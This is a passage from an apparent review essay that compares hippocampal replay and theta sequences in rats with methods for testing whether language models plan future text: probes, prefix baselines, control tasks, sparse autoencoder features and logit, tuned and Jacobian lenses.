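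### Two arms in alternation

Kay and colleagues recorded 1,756 cells in 12 rats on a W-shaped maze. As a rat ran up the centre arm, often at about 50 cm a second, cells for the left and right arms could fire in alternate theta cycles, so activity represented one arm for about 125 milliseconds and then the other. The alternation was more common as rats approached the choice point than after they passed it, and it did not require them to stop or look around.

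Some alternation would occur by chance. If each cycle represented left or right at random with equal probability, one in eight runs of four cycles would alternate perfectly. Kay and colleagues therefore shuffled the order of the cycles in their data. The observed amount of alternation was unlikely under shuffling (P = 0.0034), and 93 of the 141 periods of alternation were individually significant at the 5 per cent level.

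The decoded arm did not reliably predict which way the rat would go. The activity represented both arms before the rat entered one, so a representation of the left arm could not by itself have been a decision to turn left. Kay and colleagues reason that activity representing the arm the rat does not choose must represent a possible future. But the rat had to alternate between the outer arms, so on a correct trial the unchosen arm was the outer arm it had visited last. That activity could therefore have been a memory of the last visit.

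The same experiment offers a new explanation for firing that depends on the rat's next turn. Cells that fired more before one turn also fired somewhat before the other, mainly in the second half of the theta cycle, when the hippocampus represents places away from the animal. Averaging over many runs would make this rapid switching between the two options look like a steady difference in firing rate, so a researcher might mistake a cell that helped represent an alternative for one that weakly encoded the rat's choice.

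When a rat's place cells represent somewhere other than its current position, that place is not always ahead of the rat, either. In *Hippocampal representations of alternative possibilities are flexibly generated to meet cognitive demands* (2024), rats foraged among several patches where the chance of reward kept changing, and their place cells represented paths ahead of them, paths behind them and places in distant patches. The review *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus* suggests that the hippocampus generates alternatives to actual experience, whether past, present or future.

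### Does replay follow the past or the coming choice?

A well that always provides food is both a likely destination and a place of many past rewards. Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan*, designed a task to separate the two. Four rats worked in a maze with a central box and eight arms, only one of which provided a large reward. On every trial, the rat had to wait in the box for 2 to 20 seconds before choosing an arm. After 4 to 15 rewards, the food moved to another arm without warning, and the rat had to search for it.

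On many search trials, the arm the rat had just visited, the arm it was about to visit and the previous goal were all different. About 20 per cent of the arm replays in the box were of the previous goal, against the 12.5 per cent expected if all eight arms were equally likely. If replay prepared the next choice, it should have favoured the arm the rat was about to visit, but that arm was over-represented in only two of the four rats, and only slightly. The arm just visited appeared less often than expected by chance, so replay wasn't simply a record of the most recent experience.

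Gillespie and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to all the search trials:

log(replay rate of an arm) = a + b₁·past + b₂·future + b₃·previous goal

Each variable is 1 if the arm belongs to that category and 0 otherwise, and exp(b) is the factor by which the category multiplies the rate. The factor was about 2 for the previous goal. The coming arm had a small effect, which was significant in three of the four rats. A similar model for trials on which the rats already knew the goal gave similar results, although replay of the current goal increased after the rat had received several rewards there.

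Sometimes a rat knew where the food was but went elsewhere. Before these errors, no rat showed the shortage of correct-arm replay that one might expect if replay guided the choice. A classifier performed at or near chance when it used the number of replays of each kind to tell correct trials from errors. The rats also kept replaying a former goal through at least two more rounds of searching and finding, long after they had stopped favouring that arm. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that replay maintains memories of important or long-unvisited places, and that other processes may use these memories later.

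They also reinterpret Pfeiffer and Foster's result. The home well had provided many rewards, which would explain why replay so often ended there. And replay might have matched the future path better than the past one only because the hippocampus avoids replaying the most recent route.

Parts of the earlier data are hard to explain this way. When Pfeiffer and Foster's rats were about to go somewhere other than home, the decoded paths still matched the coming route, and the home well appeared in them less than usual. A bias towards rewarded places doesn't predict that change. Avoidance of the last route would make other directions more likely, but it wouldn't specifically favour the one the rat was about to take.

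Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement. A rat in the open arena often had to find a new route home, whereas Gillespie and colleagues' rats knew the way to every arm and only had to remember which one to enter. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found evidence for both roles in people. Before a choice, replay of possible future paths was stronger when planning was more useful. After feedback, when there was nothing left to decide, replay favoured paths participants had visited less recently. The results from well-trained rats may therefore not apply to tasks that require more planning.

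Individual replays that look like deliberation can still be difficult to interpret. In *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning*, rats learned that one arm of a maze gave them a shock. One rat twice replayed a path up the shock arm just before a choice, then went up the safe arm. Another twice replayed the shock arm followed by the safe arm, but on trials where only one arm was open. Almost all the other replays occurred at the reward sites. A rat that replays the shock arm and then chooses the safe one may have compared the two, or it may have already decided and also happened to reactivate a memory. Pfeiffer (2018) suggests in *The content of hippocampal "replay"* that some replay may be an incidental product of existing network connections.

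### The prefrontal cortex and the use of a represented route

If the hippocampus supplies options, another region may evaluate them. Gillespie and colleagues discuss a 2019 experiment by Shin, Tang and others that points to the prefrontal cortex. Hippocampal replay did not predict which path a rat would take next, but in rats that had fully learned the task, hippocampal and prefrontal activity were more closely coordinated during replay of the path the rat was about to take than during replay of the alternative. A choice could therefore depend on which replays the prefrontal cortex responds to. Gillespie and colleagues suspect, however, that the coordination accompanies good performance without causing it.

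Evidence for prefrontal codes of future steps is mixed. Robinson and Brandon (2021), in *Skipping ahead*, review recordings in which the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex both represent future paths in alternating theta cycles. *Canonical goal-selective representations are absent from prefrontal cortex* describes a task with nine combinations of start and goal. During the delay, the activity of single prefrontal cells depended on the rat's location but not on the goal it had to remember, whether the goal was defined by its place in the maze or by its direction from the rat. This is surprising, because one would expect to find a plan in prefrontal cortex. However, as Sion points out for language models, a failed search rules out only what the method used could have detected.

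Mou and colleagues (2025) studied memories of another animal's behaviour. Sixteen rats watched a companion make a random left or right turn in a maze, and later ran in the maze themselves. The researchers focused on the hypothesis that neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal region, store what the rat saw and coordinate hippocampal replay to plan its own run. The design separates the path the rat observed from the path it last ran itself. But if the rat chooses the side it saw its companion take, the remembered turn and the planned turn are again the same.

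*Flexible goal learning involves coordinated population activity* links the hippocampus to the orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal region, in five rats that learned two new reward locations each day. The locations stayed fixed through 40 learning trials, so the rats' next goals were also places where they had recently been rewarded.

Interventions can show whether activity contributes to behaviour, but so far they have been broad. *A prefrontal-thalamo-hippocampal circuit for goal-directed spatial navigation* (2015) identifies a pathway from the prefrontal cortex through the thalamus that the hippocampus needs in order to represent routes. The finding helps locate the source of the route code but doesn't establish whether the rat's choices depend on that code.

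Other researchers have detected sharp-wave ripples as they began and cut them short with electrical stimulation. Pfeiffer and Foster note that in awake rats this impaired working memory but not memory for fixed locations. Gillespie and colleagues reply that the stimulation may have kept the rats from updating their memory of the maze, which they would have used for planning at some other time. The stimulation also stopped replays regardless of which path they represented. A more selective experiment would interrupt only replays of the left arm and measure whether the rat then turned left less often.

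## Decoding future text with probes, and the controls it needs

A probe that predicts future text from a language model's hidden states may succeed only by using information about the prefix. A model that reads the same prefix twice computes the same hidden states, even if it then writes different words, so researchers cannot hold the prefix fixed and test whether differences in the states predict the text that follows. They can run this kind of test on a rat that reaches the same junction twice, after the same turns and rewards, and goes left once and right once, because its brain activity may differ between the two visits.

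### The limit set by the prefix

Let X be the prefix, h a hidden state, and Y some later part of the output, such as the last word of the next line. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that h depends only on X, so information theory limits what any probe can find.

The uncertainty about Y is its entropy, H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the average amount by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y. Because X fixes h, someone who already knows X learns nothing more about Y from h, so I(h;Y | X) = 0. The information that X and h jointly give about Y can be split in two ways:

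I(X,h;Y) = I(X;Y) + I(h;Y | X) = I(X;Y)

I(X,h;Y) = I(h;Y) + I(X;Y | h) ≥ I(h;Y)

It follows that I(h;Y) ≤ I(X;Y). The state can contain less information about the ending than the prefix does, but never more.

The highest accuracy a probe can reach depends on how the model picks its tokens. Under greedy decoding, the model always takes the most likely token, so the prefix determines the entire output and a perfect probe is possible in principle. Under random sampling, the model draws each token at random after computing the state that the probe reads. Suppose a model is given the first line of a poem and ends the second line with "night" on 44 per cent of runs and with each of seven other words on 8 per cent. The state at the line break is identical on every run, so the best possible probe always predicts "night" and is right 44 per cent of the time.

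Repeated sampling can show the best a probe could do, but it can't produce two different plans from one prefix, because the model's states are the same across runs until it writes different tokens. After that, a difference in the states may simply reflect those tokens.

### What a rhyme sound gives away

Suppose the second line of each couplet in a collection ends in one of ten rhyme sounds, with eight words for each sound, and all 80 endings are equally likely. A blind guess is right 1 time in 80, and the uncertainty is log₂ 80, or 6.3 bits. The first line reveals the sound, which supplies log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, and leaves eight words, so a guess is then right 1 time in 8.

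A probe can therefore identify the final word 12.5 per cent of the time, ten times better than chance, even if the model has not yet chosen a word. The state only needs to contain a memory of how the first line ended. There is nothing for a plan to explain unless the state also supplies some of the remaining 3 bits.

Even those bits may come from the past. Suppose the first line is about fear, which raises the probability of "night" from 12.5 to 44 per cent and lowers that of the other seven words to 8 per cent each. The remaining uncertainty falls only from 3 bits to about 2.6, but the best guess is now right more than three times as often. A probe could therefore reach 44 per cent accuracy using only the sound and topic of the first line. Real prefixes also contain names, a style and often instructions, so the couplet probes of Ma and Rui could draw on much more information than a rhyme.

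Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, give a formal way to divide a memory into parts that do and don't help with prediction. They consider any physical system that responds to a changing signal. If s is the state of the system and x is the signal, then:

memory = I(s at time t; x at time t)

predictive information = I(s at time t; x at time t + 1)

Still and colleagues call the non-predictive part of memory, which is memory minus predictive information, "useless nostalgia". They prove that it is proportional to the energy the system wastes when the signal changes.

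Suppose the first line of each couplet also ends in one of the 80 words, all equally likely. A state that stores the word "fright" exactly holds 6.3 bits of memory. The 3.3 bits that specify its rhyme sound are predictive. The other 3 bits, which distinguish "fright" from "sight" and "light", are nostalgia if they don't affect how the next line ends. The predictive bits are both a memory and a forecast, so no measurement of information could assign them to the past or the future alone.

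Still and colleagues assume that the system has no influence on the signal. This holds when a model reads a human poet's couplet but not when it writes its own, since each token it produces becomes part of its next input. When the model is writing, its state may share information with the next word because it forecasts the word or because it helps produce it, and the formula for predictive information gives the same number in both cases.

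### States that identify their whole prefix

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost surely lead to different final hidden states at their last tokens. This holds even though many steps inside a transformer can turn different inputs into the same output.

The proof treats the squared distance between the two prompts' states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* shows how to choose weights that separate any two given prompts, so the function cannot be zero everywhere. A model with randomly chosen initial weights therefore has probability zero of giving both prompts the same state. This remains true after training, because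 gradient descent steps cannot map a region of possible weights into a set with no volume. The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a finite context length, smooth activation functions and a finite number of training steps. According to the paper, GPT-2 meets all these conditions.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for exceptions in trained models. They compared the states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no identical pair. They then took the ten prompts whose states were closest together and added every token in the vocabulary to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again none matched. Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens exactly from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small. However, it used the states at every position in a layer, and the researchers leave efficient recovery from a single state to future work.

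If a state identifies its prefix, the inequality I(h;Y) ≤ I(X;Y) becomes an equality. The state then contains all the information the prefix holds about the future, whether or not the model has planned anything. A sufficiently powerful probe could reconstruct the text, run a copy of the model on it and predict how the line will end. A probe can show how accessible the information is, but that depends on the probe as well as the model. States for different texts can also be very close together. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest states were only 0.001 apart, so an ordinary probe might miss a distinction that exists mathematically.

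### From the next few tokens to the next paragraph

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to predict several tokens ahead from one hidden state. Their model, the 28-layer GPT-J-6B, continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City", and they asked whether "York" can already be predicted from the state at "in". They trained linear models to predict later tokens from a state, and they also copied the state into a second run of GPT-J with an unrelated prompt to see what it would write. The most successful version replaced that prompt with ten vectors trained to make the second run reproduce the original continuation.

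For the token after next, this method matched GPT-J's own output in more than 48 per cent of cases. A bigram baseline, which uses only how often one token follows another, reached 20.1 per cent. At layer 14, where the trained vectors worked best, the linear models reached about 25 per cent. Accuracy rose with GPT-J's confidence in the next token, from 26 per cent when it was below 30 per cent to 95 per cent when it was above 90 per cent.

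Several features of the test favored the decoder. Pal and colleagues used only places where GPT-J had correctly predicted the next token of the text, so predictable passages were probably over-represented. By their formulas, the second run also receives the tokens in between, so "New" is already there when the model has to produce "York". The bigram baseline ignored the earlier context, which averaged 535 tokens in the test data. The results show that a state contains some information about tokens beyond the next one, though much of it could consist of familiar phrases that the model has begun to complete.

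In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small networks with one hidden layer to predict properties of a model's whole answer from its hidden states at the end of the prompt. The model generated its answers by greedy decoding, and the researchers treated better-than-chance prediction as sufficient evidence of planning. The targets included the answer's length, the number of steps in a mathematical solution, the animal a story would introduce and the option the model would choose after an explanation. Two other targets were whether the model would answer a difficult question correctly and whether it would judge a statement correctly after discussing it.

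For Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the predicted and actual lengths had a Spearman correlation of 0.85, where 1 means they rank the answers in the same order. The correlation for the number of steps was 0.82. In the other four tasks, the probes did better than the random-guessing baseline.

A probe could get these results even if the model had no plan, because the prompt contains clues about the response. One prompt, about why oceans are important to the global ecosystem, calls for a longer answer than a question about the capital of France. A math problem with many quantities usually needs many steps, and a hard question is more likely to get a wrong answer. Random guessing is a weak baseline because it doesn't use these clues.

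Dong and colleagues did consider one kind of shortcut. If a model may answer in French or English, a probe can predict "oui" or "yes" just by detecting the language of the first token. In the multiple-choice task, they asked the model to explain before it chose, so that its opening words would not reveal the choice. This removes clues from the start of the answer, but a probe could still use clues in the question.

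The researchers also trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another. The correlations for Qwen2-7B-Instruct fell to 0.64 for length and 0.66 for steps, still far above zero. The probes are therefore unlikely to have merely learned quirks of one dataset, but they could have relied on question difficulty, which would be useful in both. When asked to estimate the length of their own answers, the models did much worse than the probes. The researchers interpret this gap as evidence that the models have a plan they can't report. However, the probes were trained on many labelled examples of each model's answer lengths, and the models received no such training.

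In two tasks, Dong and colleagues also applied their probes at later points in the answer. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that the models outline an answer, concentrate on local wording and then return to the overall plan. But the probes were trained on states at the end of the prompt, so accuracy could also have fallen because the format of the same information had changed, as memory codes in monkeys do during a delay.

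In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover a whole paragraph before the model wrote it. They recorded the hidden states of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at the token that separates two paragraphs. One method copies these states into a fresh run that contains only a paragraph break and lets the model continue. Another uses a linear map to turn the states into a vector, which a separate network, SONAR, decodes into text.

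To score the results, they converted the recovered and original paragraphs into vectors and computed the cosine between them, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. Another language model judged whether the paragraphs were at least about related general subjects.

| Source of the paragraph | Cosine similarity | Related subject |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh run with no information | 0.20 | 4% |
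| Fresh run with copied states | 0.43 | 43% |
| Linear map and SONAR | 0.55 | 76% |
| New attempt by the model with the full prefix | 0.82 | 99% |

The last row is a rough ceiling, because the model sampled at a temperature of 0.3 and didn't write the same paragraph twice even with the full prefix. A fresh run given the first five tokens of the original paragraph scored 0.50. Only 15 per cent of the paragraphs decoded from copied states and 3 per cent of those from the linear map matched the original in detail, with some supporting facts, compared with 79 per cent of the model's new attempts.

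None of the weaker baselines included the earlier text. A document about kidney disease will probably continue to discuss kidneys, so a decoder given only the topic of the previous paragraph might also have produced many related subjects. Pochinkov and colleagues define planned content as content that can be decoded before the model generates it, but they acknowledge that a complex probe might infer plans that are not there.

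Another experiment measured when the next paragraph's topic becomes readable in Gemma 2 9B. Across 20 pairs of topics, the average similarity to the second topic was 0.12 just before the paragraph break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. If the prompt named the second topic, as it did in a related test about cleaning a house and then monster trucks, the state at the break could hold an instruction that the model had just retrieved. Such retrieval is more than a lingering trace of the prompt, which should have been equally strong before the break, but it doesn't require the model to have worked out any of the paragraph's content in advance.

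### Decodable without a plan

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen object to inferring planning from decoding. They imagine a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the later numbers from the model's state at "6". For example, it could predict the tenth number after 6, which is 26, by adding 20 itself. The model can continue the sequence without representing 26, because it only needs a rule for getting from each number to the next.

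They also repeated the animal experiment of Dong and colleagues. They took the first sentences of 1,000 children's stories and asked models to continue each with a sentence that introduced an animal. They kept only the stories with the four most common animals, which usually left at least 600. For Llama-3-8B, a probe at the last token of the prompt reached an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer but the first. F1 combines the share of a probe's answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and random guessing among four equally common animals would score about 0.25. The two best Qwen3 models reached about 0.6, and the others stayed below 0.5.

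Hanna and Ameisen then tested whether the model used what the probe had found. They paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal, and replaced the first prompt's last-token states, at all layers at once, with those of the second. If the states had contained a chosen animal, the continuation should have featured the second prompt's animal. In every model tested, it did so in under 10 per cent of cases, and in more than 70 per cent the original animal didn't change.

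This is strong evidence that the last token did not hold a plan that controlled the rest of the sentence. It doesn't show that the model had no such plan anywhere, because the original story remained in the prefix and the model could still attend to it. A plan stored at several positions would survive a change to one of them. Llama-3-8B, the only model that both studies tested, also responded more to the replacement than most of the others. But the wording of the continuations gives no sign of preparation either. One mentions "a small, curious fox", but those adjectives fit many animals, so they don't show that the model was preparing to write "fox".

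### Baselines and control tasks

The simplest baseline ignores the prefix and always gives the most frequent answer. If 30 per cent of the lines in a collection end in "night", a probe has to beat 30 per cent accuracy. Dong and colleagues dealt with this by balancing the number of examples in each category. This step is necessary because, if a model always writes the same word, any probe could predict its output perfectly without learning anything from the model's states.

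A prefix-only baseline makes the same prediction as the probe, but from the text instead of the hidden states. In the couplets, it might receive the rhyme sound and the topic words of the first line. Comparing the probe with this baseline can reverse a study's conclusion. Sion tested whether a probe could use a model's states to identify the continuation of a route that the model had not chosen in a small world described in text. The examples came in pairs, and a pair counted as correct only if both answers were right. On 293 pairs, the probe scored 0.020, while a baseline that used the text and the model's choice scored 0.195. Even a much higher probe score would have been hard to interpret without the baseline.

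Researchers have to decide how capable the baseline should be. A count of topic words may miss clues that an attentive reader would notice. An exact copy of the model, given the prefix, can predict a greedy continuation perfectly, so no probe could beat it even if the model had a plan. If an independent model given the prefix matches the probe, the probe's success can be explained without a plan, but the probed model may still have one.

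Conditional probing asks how much a state adds to a given baseline. Let B stand for some information from the prefix, such as the rhyme sound. The researcher trains one probe on B alone and another on B together with the hidden state, and compares their scores:

gain = score(B and h) − score(B)

If the scores measure information, the gain estimates I(h;Y | B), or at least the part the probe can extract. In the example about fear, a state that contained the sound and the topic would add about 0.4 bits to a baseline that contained only the sound. Adding the topic to B would reduce the gain to zero, showing that the extra information came from the topic. If B is the entire prefix, I(h;Y | B) is zero because the prefix determines the state. A probe of limited power may still predict better from the state than from the text alone, because the model has processed the text into a form that is easier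 to use. That form could be a plan or just a good summary.

A control task tests how much a probe can learn by itself. Sion credits Hewitt and Liang (2019) with the case for such controls. For couplets, a researcher could assign an arbitrary word to each first-line ending, so that "fright" always went with "cabbage" and "spring" with "ladder", and train the same kind of probe to predict the assigned word. Nothing in the couplet would lead the model to plan "cabbage", so a high score would mean that the probe can learn to map a memory of the first line to arbitrary labels. The probe's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on the control task.

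High selectivity makes it less likely that the probe has simply memorised a table, but it does not show that the decoded word is a plan. The model has learned a real link between "fright" and "night", and a state may represent that link as an association with the previous line. Using a simple probe does not remove the problem either. Dong and colleagues found that networks with fewer than 128 hidden units sufficed for all six tasks, but a few units can be enough to detect how difficult a question is.

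### Crossing prefixes and endings

The monkey experiments separated memory from preparation by crossing cues with responses, and a researcher can try the same with prefixes and endings. One half of the design uses closely matched prefixes that lead to different endings. For instance, the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright" could follow a sentence about a storm in one version and a sentence about a candle in the other. Suppose the model ends the next line in "night" after the storm and in "light" after the candle. A decoder that uses only the line about fright must give the same answer in both versions, so it can be right in at most one.

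Sion proves a general form of this limit. If a decoder receives only information that is identical in both members of a pair, and the correct answers differ, its accuracy across balanced pairs cannot exceed 50 per cent. Sion tested this on pairs of worlds in which the model made the same choice but a different unchosen route continued. The internal representations of the two candidates were bit-for-bit identical at the point of comparison. A probe applied to later states was right 52.1 per cent of the time, not significantly different from 50 per cent (p = 0.18).

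Matching also makes it easy to set the chance level too low. A decoder that always gives opposite answers to the two members of a pair gets either both right or both wrong. Without any information, it therefore succeeds on half of the pairs, not the 25 per cent one might expect from guessing. Sion noticed this before collecting the data and switched to counting individual answers against a chance level of 50 per cent.

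Differences between the prefixes could also have explained a significant result, since two prefixes that lead to different greedy endings must differ somewhere. In the couplets, a probe could detect the storm or the candle and predict the ending from it. Matching the prefixes can rule out the sound, the last word and most of the topic as explanations, but it can never rule out the whole prefix.

The other half of the design uses different prefixes that lead to the same ending. In ordinary couplets, lines that end in "night" nearly always follow lines that end in "-ight", so the sound and the final word are correlated. A researcher could break this correlation with a second set of prompts that lead the model to "night" without a rhyme, such as a request for a sentence that ends with the opposite of "day". A probe trained on the couplets and tested on the new prompts could not succeed by detecting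 the sound of the previous line. Success would suggest that the model's internal states on both sets of prompts share a representation of "night" itself.

That would still not show that the representation is about a future word. The idea of night might be active because the model has just solved the clue, or because both prompts mention darkness. It would help to also compare prompts that activate the idea of night but lead the model to end with another word. Rainer and colleagues used similar logic in their experiment, in which different sample pictures called for the same target. Such a comparison can distinguish a code for the future word from a code for a particular earlier one, but it can't distinguish a forecast from an intention.

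### Words decoded before listeners hear them

Neuroscientists have had a similar dispute about human listeners. Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, recorded brain activity from electrodes on the brains of nine people with epilepsy as they listened to a 30-minute podcast. The researchers trained a linear model to predict this activity from a vector for each word that reflects the word's typical use. A word's vector predicted activity better than chance as early as 800 milliseconds before the listener heard the word.

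The listeners could have been predicting. In a separate test, 50 people tried to guess each next word of the transcript and were right 28 per cent of the time on average, whereas always guessing "the" would have scored 6 per cent. Goldstein and colleagues also examined the words that the language model GPT-2 had predicted wrongly. Before such a word began, brain activity fitted the word GPT-2 had guessed, and afterwards it fitted the word the listener heard. The early effect survived when they removed the information that each word's vector shared with the previous one. They concluded that the brain continuously predicts the next word.

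But neighbouring words in ordinary speech are related. "Holmes" often follows "Sherlock", so a statistical model given the word "Holmes" can predict the probable previous word, and hence how the brain probably responded to it. The vector of a later word therefore predicts earlier brain activity even if the listener anticipated nothing.

Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, tested this explanation by replacing the brain recordings with the speech audio and, separately, with fixed word vectors that ignore context. Neither source can predict upcoming words. In both, a word's vector still predicted the data from before the word began, usually better when the word was predictable. Goldstein and colleagues had found both effects in brain activity and taken them as signs of prediction.

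Some proposed corrections did not solve the problem. When Schönmann and colleagues removed repeated word pairs such as "Sherlock Holmes", the early effect remained in the speech sounds. They then removed from each vector everything a linear model could predict from the previous word. This eliminated the relationship between neighbouring vectors, but both effects persisted in the sounds. In a commentary on the study, *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, Antonello (2026) likewise suggests that the statistics of language might explain the apparent encoding of future words.

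The result with GPT-2's wrong guesses is harder to dismiss but has the same weakness. GPT-2 computed its guesses from the preceding words, so a guessed word should usually be more closely related to them than the unexpected word that followed. The guessed word's vector might fit the earlier brain activity better for that reason alone.

As a similar control for language models, a researcher could train the usual probe on fixed vectors for the words of the prefix, which encode the text but reflect none of the model's computation. If this probe predicted the end of a line as well as one trained on hidden states, the success of the hidden-state probe would not be evidence of planning.

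*Reassessing prediction in the brain* (2024) compared the neural code before a word with the code after it. Azizpour, Westner and colleagues reanalysed the podcast recordings and added about ten hours of magnetic recordings from people listening to stories. The early effect remained even when they removed the influence of the eight preceding words, roughly two seconds of speech. They then trained a model on activity about 300 milliseconds after a word began, when the response was strongest, and tested it on earlier activity. The model worked only in a narrow window just before the word, which could account for at most about 400 milliseconds of the effect.

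The activity before a word therefore mostly did not resemble the response to hearing it. Adding the next word's vector to the model improved its predictions only after the listener had heard that word, but adding the previous word's vector still helped after the current word had begun. Azizpour and colleagues conclude that the brain continues to represent past words and that the early signal does not come from activating the next word in advance.

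A brain could also represent an expected word in a different format from a heard one, so their result counts against only one form of prediction. Even a signal that passed every control would be evidence only of a forecast, not of an intention, because a podcast listener can't influence the speaker's next word.

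## Reading internal states by their effect on later output

A probe for future text can succeed by detecting information the state retains about the prefix, so researchers also classify the contents of a state by their effect on later output. If adding a direction to the state makes "night" more likely later, that direction affects future text, regardless of which earlier text activated it. Several tools estimate these effects and express them as words.

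### What activates a feature and what it promotes

Many features come from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that approximate a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) gives the two steps, where x is the hidden state, z lists the activity of every feature and x̂ is the reconstructed state:

encoder: z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)

decoder: x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

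The function σ typically turns negative values into zero. The encoder works as a detector and the decoder as a generator, so each feature has an input side and an output side. For feature i, let eᵢ be its column of W_enc and dᵢ its row of W_dec. Let uₜ be the row of the model's output matrix that gives the score of token t. Leaving aside rescaling and the work of later layers, the two sides are:

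input side: zᵢ = σ(x · eᵢ + bᵢ)

output side: change in the score of token t = zᵢ (dᵢ · uₜ)

In an invented example, a researcher finds two features in passages about rabbits. The first has an activity of 8 on the word "rabbit", and its direction has a dot product of 0.01 with the output row for "rabbit". It adds only 0.08 to the score of "rabbit" as the next token, so "rabbit was mentioned" would be a fair label. The second is inactive on the word "rabbit" but has an activity of 5 after "His hunger was like a starving", and its direction has a dot product of 0.6 with the same row. It adds 3 to the score, which multiplies the odds of "rabbit" by about 20, so "say rabbit" is a better label.

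*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) measures this contrast with two scores, tested on features from Google's Gemma 2 models. Both use the tokens that a feature's direction promotes most, according to the output matrix. The input score measures how well these tokens match the text on which the feature is active. The output score measures how well they match the text the model generates when someone strengthens the feature. Features with high output scores worked much better for steering. Those with high input scores had relatively little effect, even when they seemed relevant to the topic.

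A correlation between a feature's activity and the model's answer doesn't reliably show how steering with the feature would change that answer. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) examined features chosen for a large coefficient relating their activity to the answer's probability. The median coefficient was about 130 to 400 times as large as the effect of steering with the feature. In 21 to 50 per cent of cases, depending on the setting, the coefficient and the steering effect had opposite signs.

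The same feature can also respond to words the model has already read and influence words it has yet to write. The "-ight" feature that Maar and colleagues found is active on words already read as well as at the line break, so it is not specific to planning. Neel Nanda's *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026) gives a reason to expect such overlap. If many parts of a network produce and use the same concept, sharing one direction for it is efficient. A model that reads, reasons about and writes the word "rabbit" may therefore have no separate feature for "rabbit" as a planned word.

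The output-side formula is also limited to effects on the next token. A plan formed at a line break should have little effect on the next token but affect one several positions later. A feature that carried the plan could therefore appear to have no effect by this measure.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Researchers can translate a whole hidden state into words in a similar way. A model normally multiplies only its final hidden state by the output matrix W_U. The logit lens applies this last step to a state from an earlier layer:

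logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here norm is the model's final rescaling step, and softmax converts scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens for any position and layer.

The logit lens relies on a direction meaning the same thing in every layer, which is roughly true near the output but not in earlier layers. Gurnee and colleagues tried it on a prompt that required Claude Sonnet 4.5 to identify Mars and then give its colour. In the later layers, the logit lens gave "Mars" and then "red", but before 58% of the model's depth it gave meaningless fragments such as "vah".

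The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, in the form of a matrix A and a constant vector b:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Ah + b))

Training adjusts A and b until the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This makes the tuned lens good at predicting the next token but less useful for showing what the model represents in its intermediate layers. In the Mars example, its top token was "red" from layer 38 on, and "Mars" appeared only lower in the list. In the earliest layers, the correction came almost entirely from b, which is the same for every text.

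This is a serious problem when looking for a planned rhyme, because the next token at the end of a couplet's first line gives little information about how the second line ends. The tuned lens recovered almost none of the expected words on the couplets that Gurnee and colleagues tested.

### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues introduced a third method, the Jacobian lens, which measures effects on later positions too. Suppose someone adds a small vector δ to the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t. The final hidden state at a later position t′ then changes by approximately:

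(∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) δ

The expression in brackets is a Jacobian, a matrix that lists how much each number in the later state changes when each number in the earlier one does. For states of 5,376 numbers, it has about 29 million entries. The researchers averaged these matrices over starting positions, over the current and all later positions, and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], over t, t′ ≥ t and prompts

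They then used the average matrix in place of all the remaining layers:

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

If J_ℓ were the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

A Jacobian computed from one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with that prompt's particular use of the concept. Averaging over many prompts dilutes effects that depend on one kind of question and keeps those that recur. In an invented example, strengthening a "spider" direction raises the score of "eight" by 2 units, but only in the 10 prompts out of 1,000 that ask about legs, and raises the score of "spider" by 0.5 units in 300 prompts. The average effect is 0.02 on "eight" and 0.15 on "spider", so the average mainly reflects a general tendency to say "spider" if the occasion arises.

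Each token t has a lens vector, vₜ = J_ℓᵀuₜ, and the token's score depends on the dot product of vₜ with the hidden state. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that, to a first approximation, vₜ is also the direction that raises the token's score fastest on average across contexts. Researchers can therefore use the same vector to look for a token in a hidden state and to strengthen it there.

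The vectors are not independent of each other. According to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), the average matrix works through a set of separate channels, and each token's vector is a weighted mixture of them:

vₜ = Σᵢ σᵢ (aᵢ · uₜ) bᵢ

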